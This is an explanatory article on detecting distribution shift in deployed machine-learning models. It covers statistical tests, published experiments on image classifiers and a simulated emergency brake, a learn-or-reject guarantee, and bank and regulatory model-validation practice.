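After deployment, the true targets often arrive late or not at all. A bank may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults. Until then, it can only check whether the model's inputs or outputs still resemble those from before deployment.

One common check is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares a new sample with a reference sample. For every value, it finds the share of each sample below that value, then measures the largest gap between the two shares. If half of the reference temperatures are below 20 °C but only 30 per cent of the new ones are, the gap at 20 °C is 0.2. The test indicates a difference between the samples if the largest gap is bigger than chance would usually produce.

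Detecting a small shift takes far more data than detecting a large one. If the input is normally distributed and the reference sample is large, a shift of one standard deviation produces a gap that reaches the usual 5 per cent alarm level with about 13 new readings. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations needs about 290. Both figures assume independent readings, but temperatures taken a minute apart are nearly the same, so a real system would need to collect data for longer.

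Noise is much harder to detect this way. Noise of σ = 0.1 doubles the cooling network's error but raises the standard deviation of the recorded temperatures only from 5 to 5.025 °C. The test would need more than a million independent readings to detect this increase. The engineer should compare consecutive readings instead. Outdoor air temperature changes little in a minute, so typical jumps of 0.7 °C would reveal the noise quickly.

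### How much data does detection need?

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways to detect shifts in MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Testing every pixel separately works poorly because an image has so many, so they first reduced each image to a few numbers. They tried principal components, random combinations of pixels, the codes of autoencoders, and the outputs of an ordinary image classifier.

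The classifier's outputs worked best overall. For each image, the classifier gives ten probabilities, one per class, and the researchers ran a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each class's probabilities. Because running ten tests raises the chance of a false alarm, they divided the 5 per cent significance level by ten, so a test counted only if chance would produce its result in no more than 0.5 per cent of cases.

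They altered the test images with noise, rotation, movement, zoom and adversarial perturbations, or removed images of one class. The table gives the percentage of trials in which this method detected the shift. The first three rows group the trials by the size of the change, and the last three by the share of the data it affected.

| Shift | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
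|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 14% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| 10% of data affected | 11% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% of data affected | 14% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% of data affected | 26% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

Weak noise often went undetected here too. With 10,000 images, the method detected Gaussian noise in 10 per cent of trials when the standard deviation was 1, 37 per cent when it was 10, and 100 per cent when it was 100. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, noise with a standard deviation of 10 is about as strong as the weakest noise in the corrupted version of CIFAR-10.

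Another popular detector is a second network that learns to tell new images from old ones. It did poorly with 100 images or fewer. With 100 images, it detected 21 per cent of shifts, while detection based on the classifier's outputs caught 47 per cent. With 10,000 images, the second network detected 67 per cent and the output-based method 79 per cent.

These results come from image classifiers. The best method may work less well for regression, because a regression network often has a single output, which contains less information than ten probabilities. One advantage of testing that output is that a change in an input the network ignores will not cause an alarm. But a refrigerant leak changes neither the cooling network's inputs nor its outputs, so no test of either can detect it.

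### When a detected shift does no harm

Rabanser and colleagues also found real shifts that did not reduce accuracy. One example used COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects, each on a turntable. They used views from 0 to 175 degrees as the original data and views from 180 to 355 degrees as the new data. Their tests detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new views.

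They also detected a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers usually treat as random samples from the same source. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, but this difference was also harmless.

Alarms for harmless shifts become more common as data accumulate, because a significance test measures how confident one can be that a difference exists, not how large it is. With a million independent temperature readings and a larger reference sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would detect a shift of about 0.02 °C, which would change the predicted power by less than 0.01 kW. An alarm should therefore also require a minimum shift size, which the engineer can take from the operating limit.

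To find out whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest having a person label the few new examples that their second network picks out as least like the old data, then measuring the model's error on them. In their experiments, this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the new examples. For the cooling unit, the engineer could attach a power meter on a few of the most unusual days.

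The error on such a sample does not estimate the average error, since the examples are deliberately unusual. A low error suggests that the model handles this shift, but does not rule out a fault that leaves the inputs looking normal.

### An alarm for an emergency brake

A vehicle's alarm has to work within seconds, so it cannot wait for thousands of images. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, 2021) tests one on an emergency-braking system in the driving simulator CARLA. A regression network estimates the distance to an obstacle from camera images, and a separate controller uses the estimate to brake. On familiar images, the estimate was off by only 0.06 m on average.

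The network is a variational autoencoder for regression. It predicts the distance and also reconstructs the image from a code that depends on the predicted distance. To check an image, the detector makes several reconstructions, usually ten, and measures the squared error of each against the image. It converts each error into a p-value, the share of 3,980 ordinary images with an error at least as high. If the p-values are p₁ to p_N, the detector combines them as

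M = ∫₀¹ Πₖ (t × pₖ^(t−1)) dt

M becomes large when many p-values are small. A running total S then accumulates the evidence from successive images. With ten reconstructions, each image changes S to

max(0, S + log M − 4)

and the alarm sounds when S exceeds 40. If all ten p-values are 0.5, log M is negative and S stays at zero. If they are all 0.01, log M is about 19, so S rises by 15 per image and passes 40 after three images. The system takes an image every 50 milliseconds, so that is 0.15 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 3 metres in that time.

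The earlier experiments on autoencoders showed that reconstruction error can miss faults. It can also respond to details that do not affect the prediction. Cai and colleagues therefore tried a second version that gives more weight to pixels with more influence on the distance estimate. The table shows results for both versions, with ranges covering settings with 5, 10 and 20 reconstructions.

| Test | Plain error | Weighted error |
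|---|---|---|
| False alarms in ordinary driving | 0 of 50 | 3–4 of 50 |
| Misses in heavier rain | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Misses at distances absent from training | 11–14 of 50 | 2–3 of 50 |
| Misses with a vehicle twice the usual size | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Each test is a simulated drive towards an obstacle. In heavy rain the distance estimate could be wrong by more than 15 m, so the alarm was detecting a dangerous shift. For the test of missing distances, the training data excluded every image taken between 15 and 45 m. The weighted version caught most of the cases that the plain version missed, but it raised false alarms on 6 to 8 per cent of ordinary drives. An emergency brake that reacted to every false alarm would be hard to accept.

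Even zero false alarms in 50 drives is weak evidence for a system that many drivers use every day, because a detector with a false alarm on 5.8 per cent of drives would still have a 5 per cent chance of producing none in 50. The shifts were also large, with rain levels of 0 to 20 on the simulator's scale in training and 30 to 100 in the test, which leaves out the mild changes that are hardest to detect.

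The larger vehicle was meant to represent a changed relation between input and target, but it also changed the image. So the alarm could detect the change without access to the true distance.

Cai and colleagues conclude that the detector is fast enough, because it finishes within the 50 milliseconds before the next image arrives. This holds for ten reconstructions, where even the weighted version took at most 34 milliseconds, but with 20 reconstructions and weighting, the longest time was 54.81 milliseconds. They measured these times on a desktop computer with a graphics card, so a car's computer might be slower. They also found no significant improvement over methods that use only the input, although including the output was one reason for choosing this kind of network.

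### Learning to predict or reject

The alarms described so far don't guarantee that the network is accurate when they don't go off. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm with such a guarantee. The algorithm receives training examples with targets and new inputs without targets, and must either output a predictor with limited error on the new data or reject the new data as a whole.

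With a chosen high probability, a predictor that the learner accepts satisfies

error on new data ≤ opt + λ + margin

All errors are root mean square errors. Opt is the lowest error that any network of the chosen kind can achieve on the training distribution, and λ is the lowest sum of training error and new error that any single such network can achieve. If the input distribution has not changed, the learner must accept with high probability. Without this condition, it could satisfy the guarantee by always rejecting.

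The term λ covers changes that the learner cannot detect from the inputs. For example, the inputs look normal after the refrigerant leak that adds 2 kW, so the learner accepts them. If the power draw has no random variation, no single network can fit the data from before and after the leak with a total error below 2 kW, so λ is 2 kW. The predictor is wrong by 2 kW, but the guarantee still holds. Without targets from the new data, the user doesn't know λ and so cannot tell that this has happened.

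The algorithm for training inputs within a bounded region works as follows:

1. It draws samples of training examples and new inputs, and rejects if any new input lies outside the region.
2. It fits a predictor that is a weighted sum of an input's similarities to the training examples. The formula for similarity is called a kernel.
3. It draws fresh inputs from both distributions and considers every weighted combination of the similarities. It rejects if the average square of any combination is noticeably larger on the new inputs than on the training inputs.
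4. Otherwise, it outputs the predictor.

The comparison in step 3 works because the difference between the fitted predictor and one that does well on both distributions is close to one of these combinations. Both predictors fit the training data, so their difference is small on that data. If no combination becomes larger on the new data, the difference must stay small on the new data too.

For example, if a model fits a straight line through zero and its slope is wrong by a small amount e, the prediction error at input x is ex, and the average squared error is e² times the average of x². Moving the inputs from N(0, 1) to N(2, 1) raises the average of x² from 1 to 5, so the learner rejects the shift. If the inputs move closer to zero, the average of x² falls and the shift passes this check. The method therefore ignores some harmless shifts that a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would detect.

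Unusually, Chandrasekaran and colleagues assume nothing about the distribution of new inputs. They do assume that the training inputs either lie in a bounded region and rarely produce extreme values of the combinations, or have tails that fall off faster than an exponential curve in every direction. The targets must be bounded or have limited extreme values in both the training and new distributions. The researchers prove that some such limit on the new targets is necessary, but nobody can check it without seeing those targets.

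The guarantee is still far from practical use. In the simplest case, targets lie between −1 and 1, the accuracy parameter is 0.1 and every other constant in the formulas is 1. The learner then rejects if any average square rises by more than 0.02 per cent. In the straight-line example, noise of σ = 0.1 raises the average square by 1 per cent, so the learner would reject the noisy data. The formula for the fresh sample requires about 10¹⁹ inputs from each distribution. The theorem then guarantees a margin of only 0.5, a quarter of the range of targets.

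These sample sizes are sufficient in the worst case, so a smaller sample might work in a particular application, but the theorem would not guarantee it. Computing time grows at a manageable rate for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, but for general deeper networks the bound on it grows exponentially with the width of the first hidden layer. The algorithm also trains its own predictor, so an engineer can't use it to certify a network that is already in service.

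### How banks test their models

Banks have long had to check the models behind their lending decisions. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) describes tests for both noise and changed conditions. The noise test measures how much predictions vary when inputs such as income or credit score change slightly, since a small change should not lead to a dramatically different loan decision. A related test alters details that should be irrelevant, such as the format of an application, and checks that the output stays the same.

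The size of the change in predicted risk is more informative than the decision alone. If a bank refuses loans above a 10 per cent risk of default, a tiny change can reverse the decision for an applicant at 9.9 per cent, even if the model is smooth. The volatility measure of Prakash R and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses the model's output before the bank applies a cut-off.

Banks test a model's resilience to changed conditions by comparing its accuracy across periods and groups of customers, and by simulating events such as a recession. They also monitor the distributions of the most important inputs. Sudjianto and Zhang advise banks to set a threshold for each of these and review the model when it is exceeded, but they let the bank choose the level.

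The threshold has to match the measure of distance. The population stability index, which banks often use, is different from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, although Sudjianto and Zhang treat the two names as synonyms. For a small shift in the mean of a normal distribution, the index is about eight times as large as the divergence when both use natural logarithms, so a threshold for one would be badly wrong for the other.

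Once the true outcomes arrive, the bank can look for the cause of a rise in error. Sudjianto and Zhang suggest matching each new customer with similar customers from the data used to develop the model, and comparing the model's errors on the two groups. If the errors are similar, the model still works for customers of that kind, and the rise probably comes from a change in the mix of customers. If they differ, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

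This method cannot distinguish a changed relation from a biased input. After the refrigerant leak, the cooling network's predictions are 2 kW too low at every recorded temperature. A thermometer that reads 5 °C too low would produce the same errors. Retraining the network would correct the predictions in both cases, but if the thermometer was the cause, they would become wrong again when somebody replaced it.

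### Do regulators set a threshold?

Sudjianto and Zhang based their account on the 2011 US guidance SR 11-7. Three US banking regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators expect a bank to validate a model, generally before first using it, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and keep monitoring it as customers and markets change.

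Under the guidance, each bank sets its own performance thresholds; there is no numerical threshold for noise, shift or error. The guidance refers to adjusting or rebuilding a model whose results persistently fall outside the bank's thresholds. It is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

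SR 26-2 covers ordinary statistical models and AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so it would apply to a regression network that predicts credit losses. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three regulators, issued a separate framework for generative and agentic AI on 4 November 2026. The framework guides the regulator's own examiners and adds no new requirements for banks, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*.

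Article 15 of the EU AI Act (2024) is binding and requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this, and also requires protection against attacks such as adversarial examples.

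Article 15 does not define "appropriate" with a number, but the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Article 13 also requires the instructions to give the level of robustness the provider tested and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. An operating limit fits this requirement well. The cooling network would probably not count as high-risk, but its instructions could still state a typical error of up to 0.3 kW between 5 and 30 °C, provided the thermometer has no offset and a random error below 0.47 °C.

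The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, gives providers more time to prepare by postponing the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and the later one to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

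ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on testing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of statistical methods, such as a noise sweep, and of formal and empirical methods. Part 2, a standard from 2023, explains how to choose and apply formal methods, such as Pal and Johnson's verification of a sensor autoencoder. Neither part sets a general pass mark, so the engineer has to decide which inputs to cover and how much error to accept.
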